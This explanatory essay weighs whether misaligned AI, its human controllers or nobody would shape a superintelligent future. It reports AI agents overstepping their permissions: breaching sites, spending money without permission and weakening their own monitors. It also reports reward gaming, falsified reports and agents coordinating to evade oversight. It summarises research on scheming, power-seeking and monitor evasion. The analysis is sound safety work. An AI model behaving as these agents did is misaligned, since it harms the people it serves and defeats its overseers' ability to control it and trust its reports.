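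Across all the interviews, the speakers also left implicit about 40 percent of the definitions and a third of the causal claims that their arguments depended on. That makes it easy to argue past each other about superintelligence, for instance by using "intelligence" in different senses. Kapoor and Narayanan had the same trouble with Alexander's reply to their essay. After reading his discussion of forecasting and persuasion several times, they still couldn't tell exactly where they disagreed with him.

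## The case that human goals, or nobody's, would decide

Someone can expect AI to become as capable and as widely used as *AI 2027* describes and still doubt that AI's own goals would decide the future. If a superintelligence reliably obeys orders, the people who give the orders decide what happens. And if many companies and states use such systems to compete with one another, the result may be a future that no person or AI intended. Someone who holds either view accepts the Deployment and Advantage premises but disputes the Goals premise.

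William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse complain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that many people who expect superintelligence assume either that alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or that it succeeds and AI solves every other problem. They list takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger. *AI 2027* also includes this danger. Its fourth takeaway is that anyone with total control over superintelligent systems could seize total power, and in its "slowdown" ending a small group gets the chance to do so.

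### The Oversight Committee

This ending begins when the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its past research. The versions can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

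Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in written English that people can read. It speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but the researchers would notice if it started plotting. They use it to work out which training methods instil the intended goals. By April 2028 its successors include Safer-4, a superintelligence that seems aligned.

Meanwhile, politicians and executives have decided whom it will obey. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses emergency powers over industry to shut down the AI projects of the company's five closest American rivals and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It must approve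 any change to the AIs' written principles, so these 10 to 20 people control the most powerful systems in the world.

Some committee members fantasise about taking over, but they are afraid of one another. Every member can read the others' conversations with the AIs, so nobody can secretly ask for help with a plot. A plotter's allies might also back out, and the AIs might be disloyal. Before the 2028 election, the committee gives both major parties equal access to its AI, partly on principle and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press.

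The AI Futures Project doesn't think this arrangement could last. The public would eventually realise how much power the committee had and demand it back. If the members disagreed, the AIs wouldn't all be on one side, and Congress might be able to take control. But some members might want to keep their power, or might fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes if they gave it up. Their AI might also be able to offer them a takeover with almost no risk of failure. The project finds both outcomes plausible, and thinks the members would have fought this out among themselves in 2028, whether or not anyone outside noticed.

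Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't recommend this ending, and they say it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. AIs wrote most of the tests that Safer-4 passed, and the human researchers know that if it is misaligned, they will find out too late. The committee could therefore be wrong about who is in charge. Safer-4 also gives China's misaligned AI a share of the resources in space in return for its cooperation, so an AI's own goals decide part of the future even in the ending where people keep control.

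### Why rulers would no longer need other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why obedient AI could make its controllers so powerful. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A plotter who tries to recruit them also risks exposure. AI systems that could do all their jobs and were loyal to one person would remove this check. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could eventually replace even the people who had supported the coup.

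The loyalty could be open. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and during an arms race the developers might never settle what the robots should do if an order was illegal. The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced most employees with obedient AIs could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until the armed forces were also using AIs loyal to him. Agent-4 passes its goals to Agent-5 in a similar way, but in this case the goals would be a person's.

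Plotters might need loyal AI in only a small part of the army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening, and a small group with exclusive access to superhuman AI hackers might be able to seize a comparable force of military robots. Forethought considers the risk much higher if one project is far ahead of the rest, because its leaders could have abilities that nobody else could match.

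Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make a similar argument about countries. They distinguish two kinds of lead. The first would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, while the second, a "strategic monopoly", would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at that state's mercy. They think the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs, though they expect rivals to threaten sabotage before any country gets that far. If they are right about the monopoly, a coup in the leading country could leave a few people ruling the world.

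All this assumes that the AIs are loyal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that a state with a decisive advantage could make itself ruler of a world that now has none. But they warn that a superintelligence outside human control "might itself become the hierarch". Forethought allows that someone might stage a successful coup with AIs that were only pretending to be loyal, and then lose power to them. A plotter would be especially easy to fool, because he couldn't ask many people to help check the AIs without revealing the plot.

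However, developers who could make an AI loyal to a chief executive could probably also make it obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Forethought recommends this, along with audits for secret loyalties. It also wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough of it to seize power. These measures would partly replace the check that soldiers provide today because they can refuse orders. They would have to be in place early, since an already powerful leader could remove many of them.

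### Superintelligence as a set of services

The committee and the coup plotters both rely on AIs that can pursue large, open-ended aims on someone's behalf. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people could have superintelligent abilities without building such AIs. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a limited task. Together they could eventually do every task at a superhuman level, including developing new services. AI research could still accelerate because services would automate more of its steps, but no single system would be improving itself in pursuit of its own aims.

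Translation is one of Drexler's examples. A translation system could outperform any human translator and draw on extensive knowledge of the world, and its job would still end once it produced the translation. Planning and advice are harder cases, because an adviser trained to bring about good results has a reason to manipulate its client into choosing the option it rates highest. His alternative is a system that sets out several options with the likely benefits, drawbacks and risks of each, and can do its job equally well whichever one the client picks. Officials who used such a system would be much safer than those who rely on Agent-5.

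If AI took this form, the future would depend on the goals of the people who ordered the services. Drexler warned that this wouldn't make AI safe, because services could empower bad actors and someone could use them to build dangerous agents.

Critics reply that competition rewards autonomy. An investor would rather tell an AI to grow a sum of money than commission and coordinate thousands of separate services, and a company that waited for human approval at every step would lose business to one that didn't. Drexler answered part of this in advance by arguing that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, because a president can choose between two excellent plans in an afternoon, a small delay even in a race. That seems right for a decision made once a month, but much less so for the thousands of smaller decisions a company makes every day, or for defence against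 a cyberattack that is over in seconds. Enough small decisions can also settle a large one before anyone asks the president to make it.

Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, so developers clearly want systems that can work by themselves. This is consistent with Drexler's view, since he expected agents to be one type of service among others. A coding agent that finishes its assignment and stops fits his model, but one that carried an aim of its own from one assignment to the next would not.

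### When institutions stop needing people

Companies pay people because they need their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI could remove these reasons even if no AI ever sought power, a process they called gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how it would unfold in three areas.

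In the economy, AI would replace workers and then decision-makers. In culture, AI would produce most of what people read and watch, and might exploit their weaknesses to hold their attention. In politics, an efficient bureaucracy run by AI would have little need for democratic participation. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* hints at this. By 2029, its characters can see that nearly all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, and the scenario compares the country to a poor one with giant oil fields.

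The three changes would reinforce one another. Companies that no longer needed workers could lobby for laws that suited them, and AI-made culture could persuade people that it was sensible to hand more decisions to AI. Nobody would have to intend the result, because each manager who delegated a decision to a better system would be acting reasonably, and any who refused would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI do what its developers intend isn't enough.

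Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, that the convincing versions of this story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. People would stop earning wages, but the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. AI then takes over all the work, and output rises to 1,000. The owners get all of it, but a 10 percent tax would raise 100 units, as much as the whole economy used to produce. Everyone could be better off than before if somebody could still make the owners pay the tax.

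Defenders of the theory doubt that people without economic value could insist on this. Workers who lose their savings can earn more money, but people who live entirely on dividends or benefits have no other way to support themselves if the state stops protecting them. People can also keep formal ownership after losing control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Others have pointed out that this example suggests a more violent loss of power, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after each defied Parliament.

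Davidson's best argument is that only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If alignment works, each of them can ask a truthful superintelligence whether they are about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to agree on how to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

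Defenders reply that he overestimates how much such people control. A chief executive who put humanity's long-term interests ahead of this year's results might lose the job. Leaders might also fail to agree on how to share the gains from cooperating, or might be content with a century of wealth and let the AIs have what came after. This last possibility fits the theory awkwardly, because those leaders would be getting what they wanted.

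Davidson also constructed the best version of the theory he could, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this version, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The AIs don't seek power, but they flatter their users, play down distant dangers and spend some resources on projects of no value to anyone. The people who rely on AI most gain an advantage over others, even as humanity's total share of resources shrinks. These people also adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. More careful people use AI less and lose influence. Davidson doubts that AIs would stay slightly misaligned for long, since millions of them would be working on alignment for years. They would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

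### Whether people would fight back

The gradual story also depends on people accepting the changes it describes. Jedlička objects that its feedback loops all make matters worse, and that it leaves out the movements, political conflicts and changes of mind that have redirected earlier technologies. People also act on what they expect. Depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them redundant might try to stop it long before it does. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption could come from the expectation of superintelligence as well as from the technology itself.

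Voters and owners have the legal means to redirect companies and governments, and a gradual decline would give them time to do so. Davidson thinks this is a good reason to worry less about a gradual decline than about a coup, which might be irreversible by the time anyone noticed. But his own report on coups suggests a difficulty, which is that strikes and civil disobedience work because an employer or government needs the people who take part, and that need shrinks as AI takes over their jobs. People would therefore lose power to resist as the danger became clearer. Early opposition would be much more effective, but it would depend on a forecast that many people would still reject.

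### The same capability with different loyalties

Suppose that every leading AI is a superintelligence and that companies and governments use such systems everywhere. We can then hold capability fixed and change only the AIs' loyalty and the number of competitors.

| What the AIs serve | One dominant project | Several projects of similar strength |
|---|---|---|
| The people who control them | Those people's goals prevail | The controllers compromise, or competition produces a result that none of them wanted |
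| Their immediate tasks, with some dishonesty but no wish for power | The controllers' goals mostly prevail, distorted by bad advice | Possibly nobody's goals prevail |
| Lasting goals of their own | The AIs' goals prevail | The AIs fight or bargain over the outcome |

*AI 2027* comes close to making this comparison. Agent-5 and Safer-4 are both superintelligent, belong to the same company and appear within about four months of each other. Safer-4 gives a committee the power to choose and would follow if the committee changed its mind. In the race ending, Agent-5's goals prevail over everyone else's, and it would not change course if the committee did.

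The effect of adding more AI projects depends on whose goals the AIs pursue. If they obey their controllers, more projects make it harder for one person to seize power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now wants to spread power across more companies and countries. More projects would also increase the competition that drives gradual disempowerment, which may be one reason to combine this proposal with a delay, as the AI Futures Project does. If all the AIs have goals of their own, extra projects might only change which AIs people lose control to.

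Superior capability therefore makes control over AI very important, but doesn't show who will have it. The claim that "the goals of these AIs will determine the future" is true of Safer-4 only in the sense that its goals include doing what the committee wants. The AIs' own goals would decide the future only if their controllers hadn't chosen those goals and couldn't change them.

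## Whether such systems would have goals of their own

An AI whose aims differed from its instructions would shape the future only if those aims outlasted a single task and concerned the distant future. They would have to outlast a single task because a plan for taking control would run through thousands of tasks and several generations of models. They would have to concern the distant future because such a plan could take years. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 builds up industry for more than two years before it acts, and a system that cared only about finishing its current task would have no reason to wait that long.

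To act as one side, the AI's copies would also need to want the same state of the world. Copies of a model tend to behave alike because they run on the same trained network, but they can still have different aims. Two copies that each want the highest score on their own task, for example, want different things, just as two candidates who each want to be president do.

### Different goals, similar means

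In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs would seek power, without assuming what they would want it for. His example was a robot built to play chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't win games while off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, which would help it win more games.

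Bostrom developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with many different final goals would have reason to seek the same means. These means include survival, resources, better technology, greater intelligence and preserving the goals themselves. If he is right, a harmless-sounding goal could bring an AI into conflict with people who needed the same resources or wanted to change its goals.

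The thesis assumes that the AI has a goal it can pursue without limit. Drexler's translation system would gain little from surviving once it had finished a translation. But developers also want agents to finish long jobs, and they reward agents that succeed. Agents succeed more often when they plan ahead, get the access they need and work around obstacles, so training favours this behaviour.

That explains why AIs might become good at pursuing distant goals, but not why the goals would be their own. A building contractor, for example, can work towards a client's goal for years and then move on to the next client. The argument also has to explain how an AI's aims come to differ from its instructions.

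### How means could become ends

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, sets out six hypotheses about the goals Agent-3 might pursue. In the scenario, Agent-3 is the model that automates the work of research engineers. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Each person's estimates add up to more than 100 percent because an AI can have several kinds of goal.

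| What Agent-3 might pursue | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals its developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers meant, even where they wrote something different | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or whatever training would have rewarded | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, including useful means such as knowledge and resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
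| Something else, such as ideas from fiction or moral philosophy | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The company trains the AI to follow the developers' written goals, which makes the AI more likely to adopt them. But graders can reward only what they notice, so an AI that only seems honest may score as well as one that is honest. The developers' unwritten intentions are vaguer, and hundreds of employees may not share the same ones. A capable AI would understand roughly what the developers meant, but it might not care.

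Training could distort an AI's goals without anyone noticing. Suppose the written goals tell Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, and it stops work to consider whether humanity would be better off if its company slowed down. It would finish fewer tasks, so training would favour an AI that found a convenient reason to keep working.

Kokotajlo and Larsen disagree most about reward, to which they gave 50 and 5 percent respectively. The argument for it is that the surest way to get a reward is to try to get one, so training should eventually favour AIs that try. But Kokotajlo points out that people also learn from rewards, and few of them become obsessed with the reward itself, though heroin addicts come closest.

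An experiment with a small neural network shows how an AI can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers trained the network to find cheese in virtual mazes and always put the cheese near the top right corner. When they later put it somewhere else, the network went past the cheese and headed for the corner. Seeking the corner would have earned the same reward in training as seeking the cheese, and the network had mostly learned the goal its trainers didn't intend.

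In Kokotajlo's account of how means become ends, a language model first learns from text to imitate almost any character. Further training fixes it in the role of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, probably with roughly the intended goals. Its developers then train it to do long tasks by itself. Collecting information, accumulating resources and flattering people all help with these tasks, and at first the AI works out why each time. This reasoning uses computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it and leaves the habit of doing these things. The AI then seeks resources for their own sake. Later training changes its goals less and less, perhaps partly because the AI has learned to behave as its trainers expect.

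People, too, can come to value a means for its own sake, as when someone saves money to feel safe and eventually can't bear to spend it. But pursuing a means without checking whether it serves the goal works well only if the means is nearly always useful. If enough training tasks penalised hoarding, training would favour an AI that still checked whether the resources helped.

All three forecasters also gave at least an 80 percent chance that Agent-3 would pursue one goal in some circumstances and a different one in others. For example, it might obey a written rule when one plainly applied and otherwise do whatever scored well. Kokotajlo adds that an AI's goals may be stable only in situations like those in its training, and that it might act unpredictably but very competently elsewhere. Running the world would be unlike anything in its training, so its goals might change just as it gained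 the power to act on them, though this wouldn't necessarily return control to people.

Lifland told AXRP that alignment was probably one of the hardest parts of the scenario to predict. The team met at a whiteboard and tried to decide what the AIs would be trying to do at each stage and why. He thought the team had made the AIs misaligned mostly because that was its median view when it started. Lifland himself was "generally confused" about how likely alignment was to succeed. He has since tried a simple model in which success depends on how much computing power a company uses for alignment and how good its leaders' decisions are. He thinks the model lacks the most important part, a way to predict which goals a given training process will produce.

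### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AIs would tend to seek power. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They showed that in a large class of simplified environments, most possible goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open.

In a simple hypothetical case, an AI can turn left, where the only outcome is being switched off, or right, where it can choose among nine other outcomes. Each of the ten outcomes is given a random value, independently of the rest. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies to the right nine times out of ten. An AI that always chose the best outcome would avoid being switched off with 90 percent of these random goals, even though survival isn't specified in any of them.

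The example also shows the limits of the result. It assumes that the AI chooses perfectly and that all goals are equally likely, whereas real training makes some goals much more likely than others. "Power" here means only having more options. The AI is alone in the example, so it can get them without taking anything from anyone.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* by asking what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He found that such an agent would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He didn't find a tendency towards the other means on the list, such as self-preservation, since an agent with random desires might prefer a world without itself. Gallow concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would probably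 lead to catastrophe.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems don't establish that AIs would seek power in the way people who fear a catastrophe expect. Wanting some power is very different from wanting enough to disempower humanity. Most people would like more money, but few would find it worthwhile to try to take everyone else's.

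However, developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so we can't learn much about real systems from either the theorem or Gallow's reply. Training might produce AIs that seek power much more or much less than an AI with random goals would. The argument about training is therefore more important than the theorems, and researchers can test parts of it on existing models.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

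In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then checked whether the choices fitted a single ranking.

"Utility Engineering" reports a test for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model answering at random would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to the three questions form one. The largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time. More capable models also gave answers more similar to one another's, and in open-ended questions the largest models picked the outcome they ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time.

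Mazeika and colleagues found mixed evidence that models favour having power. Larger models were more opposed to gaining it by force. They moderately favoured other kinds of power, but no more than smaller models did. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their values, one of the tendencies Gallow did expect. The researchers cautioned that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

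In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose, because a model that only answers questions about outcomes doesn't have to act on its answers. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences. They chose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as alphabetical sorting, more often than the shorter version of a creative one. Nearly all the models liked questions similar to what they wrote about when they could write anything, and avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

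The models' preferences were also similar. When the researchers ranked the types of question by each model's preference, the median correlation between two models was about 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For work in different industries, it was only about 0.5 to 0.6. This suggests that similar training gives different models similar preferences. But a preference for some tasks over others isn't a plan for the future, and a shared dislike of real estate work, for example, gives two models no reason to cooperate.

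Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for an outcome they preferred. They first replicated the consistent rankings in seven models. Then they told each model that if its essay, grant proposal, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either highly or near the bottom. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work for the favoured outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

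When told directly to make an effort, the models produced the better version 76.8 percent of the time, so they could have done better work. They also responded to some consequences. When the prize would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work for a competition that mentioned no prize. So they seem to have learned to avoid helping with harm, but not to strive for the outcomes they say they prefer. The experiment used short writing tasks, so it does not show what an agent would do over days of work.

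### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Even a strong preference might not survive a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different wrong things each time. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers defined "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance. If bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.03, for example, error-incoherence is 0.03/0.04, or 75 percent.

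Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on programming and on questions about science and safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend for hard questions was noisy. The researchers concluded that future AIs would be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue an unintended goal consistently.

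The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this isn't what people normally mean by "incoherent". By this measure, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent, while a superb planner could score as very incoherent if its few mistakes were all different. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the result might come from the questions, because a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one, whichever model is answering.

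In replies to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, members of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications, especially for superintelligence. They defended the finding about longer tasks as very robust. They also argued that people would be much better off with an AI whose unintended aims varied, because its copies wouldn't all pursue the same aim and no copy would pursue one aim for long.

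That argument fits the goals premise well, since it concerns whether aims last and whether copies share them. But Hägele and colleagues make an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong behaviour. In those cases, they expect a more capable model to produce that behaviour more consistently. Their experiments didn't test this, because the tasks had clear right answers. The recent incidents at AI companies suggest that it happens in practice.

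### What agents have done

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by October 16. Most were from May or June. OpenAI set up its list of cases after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The list covers all kinds of unintended behaviour, so a case on it need not involve a goal of the AI's own.

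In one case that OpenAI classed as critical, an agent researching a question downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned several times whether this was ethical, then carried on. OpenAI didn't name the website, so it is unclear whether it was the Australian Medicare data portal that an OpenAI agent breached in June. Information Age reported that the Australian government didn't hear of the Medicare breach until September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In another case on OpenAI's list, a model spent cryptocurrency it had no permission to use, after reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned the money.

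Other cases involved deception. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that invented earnings figures it couldn't find and presented them as real. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies wrote notes for their own later use that included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. An unreleased model's notes included an instruction to disregard its normal constraints. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* quotes an unreleased model's message: "You do not answer to corporations or governments."

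Some agents also helped one another. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a little-visited German programming wiki for about two months to exchange advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a way for the others to continue.

On October 20, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour. One was told not to send messages in the company's chat system during a search, and it treated this instruction as a reason to silence safety alerts. The other removed a monitor while copying code from another project. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that this agent then falsely told the user it had not removed the monitor.

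Other companies' models have misbehaved too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 21 incidents from Anthropic's own reports on its recent models in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Anthropic (2026) also describes an agent that offered code to a free software project. When a volunteer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

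More reassuringly, Google reported in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests Google had built to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, however, the model did try to game its grading. The tests are evidence against a strong general urge to escape monitoring, but they are weaker evidence about a model that can recognise a test, because a model with something to hide would have reason to behave well in one.

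OpenAI warned that its reports describe individual cases and do not measure how common misbehaviour is. Its models do so much work that even very rare faults would produce a long list of cases.

### Three explanations and how to test them

OpenAI has suggested that the monitoring cases could be examples of "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent tries too hard to finish its task. That would fit the agent that removed a monitor to make its code match the original, and the one that spent someone else's money. If this is the explanation, agents can be expected to leave barriers alone when they have a permitted way to finish the task, and not to single out monitors.

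Training may also have taught agents to cheat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks there is reason to believe that OpenAI's agents were rewarded for successful cheating because the program that scored them didn't detect it. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, without consistently flagging how the model got the data. Gaming the reward explains the invented figures better than over-persistence does, since inventing an answer only makes the job look finished. If this explanation is right, cheating should become less common when developers retrain the agents with graders that catch it, but any kinds of cheating the new graders miss should persist.

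An agent with an independent goal would pursue the same outcome across unrelated tasks, even when this meant failing the task and losing the reward. None of the cases above clearly shows this. The message about not answering to corporations comes closest in tone, but the AI doesn't name anything it wants to achieve. It could also be imitating the many fictional AIs that make such speeches, a possibility on Kokotajlo's list. The agents on the wiki did cooperate, and they continued after people tried to stop them. But they were exchanging tips that would help each with its own work, as students might share exam answers without any common purpose.

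According to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, OpenAI is trying to find out whether the agents in the monitoring cases were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to give agents pairs of tests, rerun them from the same point to see how their behaviour varies, and examine the activity inside the models.

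Researchers could test an agent on two versions of the same programming job, one with a safety monitor in the way and one with some other component there. An agent that was merely overzealous should remove both about equally often. If the agent removed the monitor much more often, that would suggest it was trying to avoid oversight, though it might have learned to do so because monitors had caught it cheating.

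Researchers can apply the idea behind the "hot mess" study to real misconduct by rerunning the agent. If the agent disabled the monitor in 3 of 1,000 reruns, the original case would look like a random error. If it did so in 900, the agent would have a consistent disposition to disable the monitor, and its copies would presumably share it.

Researchers look inside the models partly because they can't always trust what an AI writes about its reasons. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. An agent that had learned to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning could look less misaligned there while behaving much as before.

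If means become ends as Kokotajlo describes, the three explanations could also describe stages in a single system's development. Over-persistence today could then be the beginning of an independent goal, even if no agent has one yet. Developers could test for such a goal by giving agents tasks in which extra access or computing power was available but useless, and collecting it lowered their score. An agent that kept collecting these resources after it understood this would be treating them as an end, rather than as a means to finish its work or earn a reward.

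## What current systems show about hacking and strategy

*AI 2027* predicts superhuman strategy, hacking and weapons development. Researchers have tested existing systems extensively on hacking and less thoroughly on strategy. A system can excel at a task and still have no advantage over an equally good opponent, so a good test result doesn't necessarily support the Advantage premise. For example, an AI that finds 1,000 flaws in a program helps an attacker only if the program's developers haven't already repaired them, perhaps with the same AI.

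### Flaws in widely used software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave about 50 organisations early access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a total of more than 10,000 serious flaws after the first month.

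Anthropic also used the model to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model found one in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices. The flaw would have let criminals create a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's developers have since fixed it.

Most of these flaws seem to be real, but many are less serious than Anthropic's first figures suggested. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94 percent. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that highly.

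Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. If he is right about the other models, defenders have less time than Anthropic thought, because attackers may already have tools just as good.

### Attacks on practice networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost 3 times longer each year. By February 2026, its estimated doubling time was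 4.7 months, or about 6 times longer each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so AISI could no longer measure its limit.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

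In both simulations, the attacker starts with access to a small, undefended network. The results show great skill at a long and difficult task, but AISI cautions that they don't show how well a model would do against a real, defended network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, included some defences. In June its developers reported that leading systems could get past some of them, but missed hidden weak points, struggled with long attacks and left warning signs. They described the systems as "far from reliable end-to-end attackers".

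### The breach of Hugging Face

A month later, OpenAI's models broke into a real company. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop models from hacking. The test gave the models no direct internet access, but OpenAI (2026) reported that they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. The models inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, so they broke into its systems and took the answers. OpenAI found no sign that they were pursuing anything else, so the incident is an extreme case of cheating on a test and weak evidence of a goal that lasts from one task to the next.

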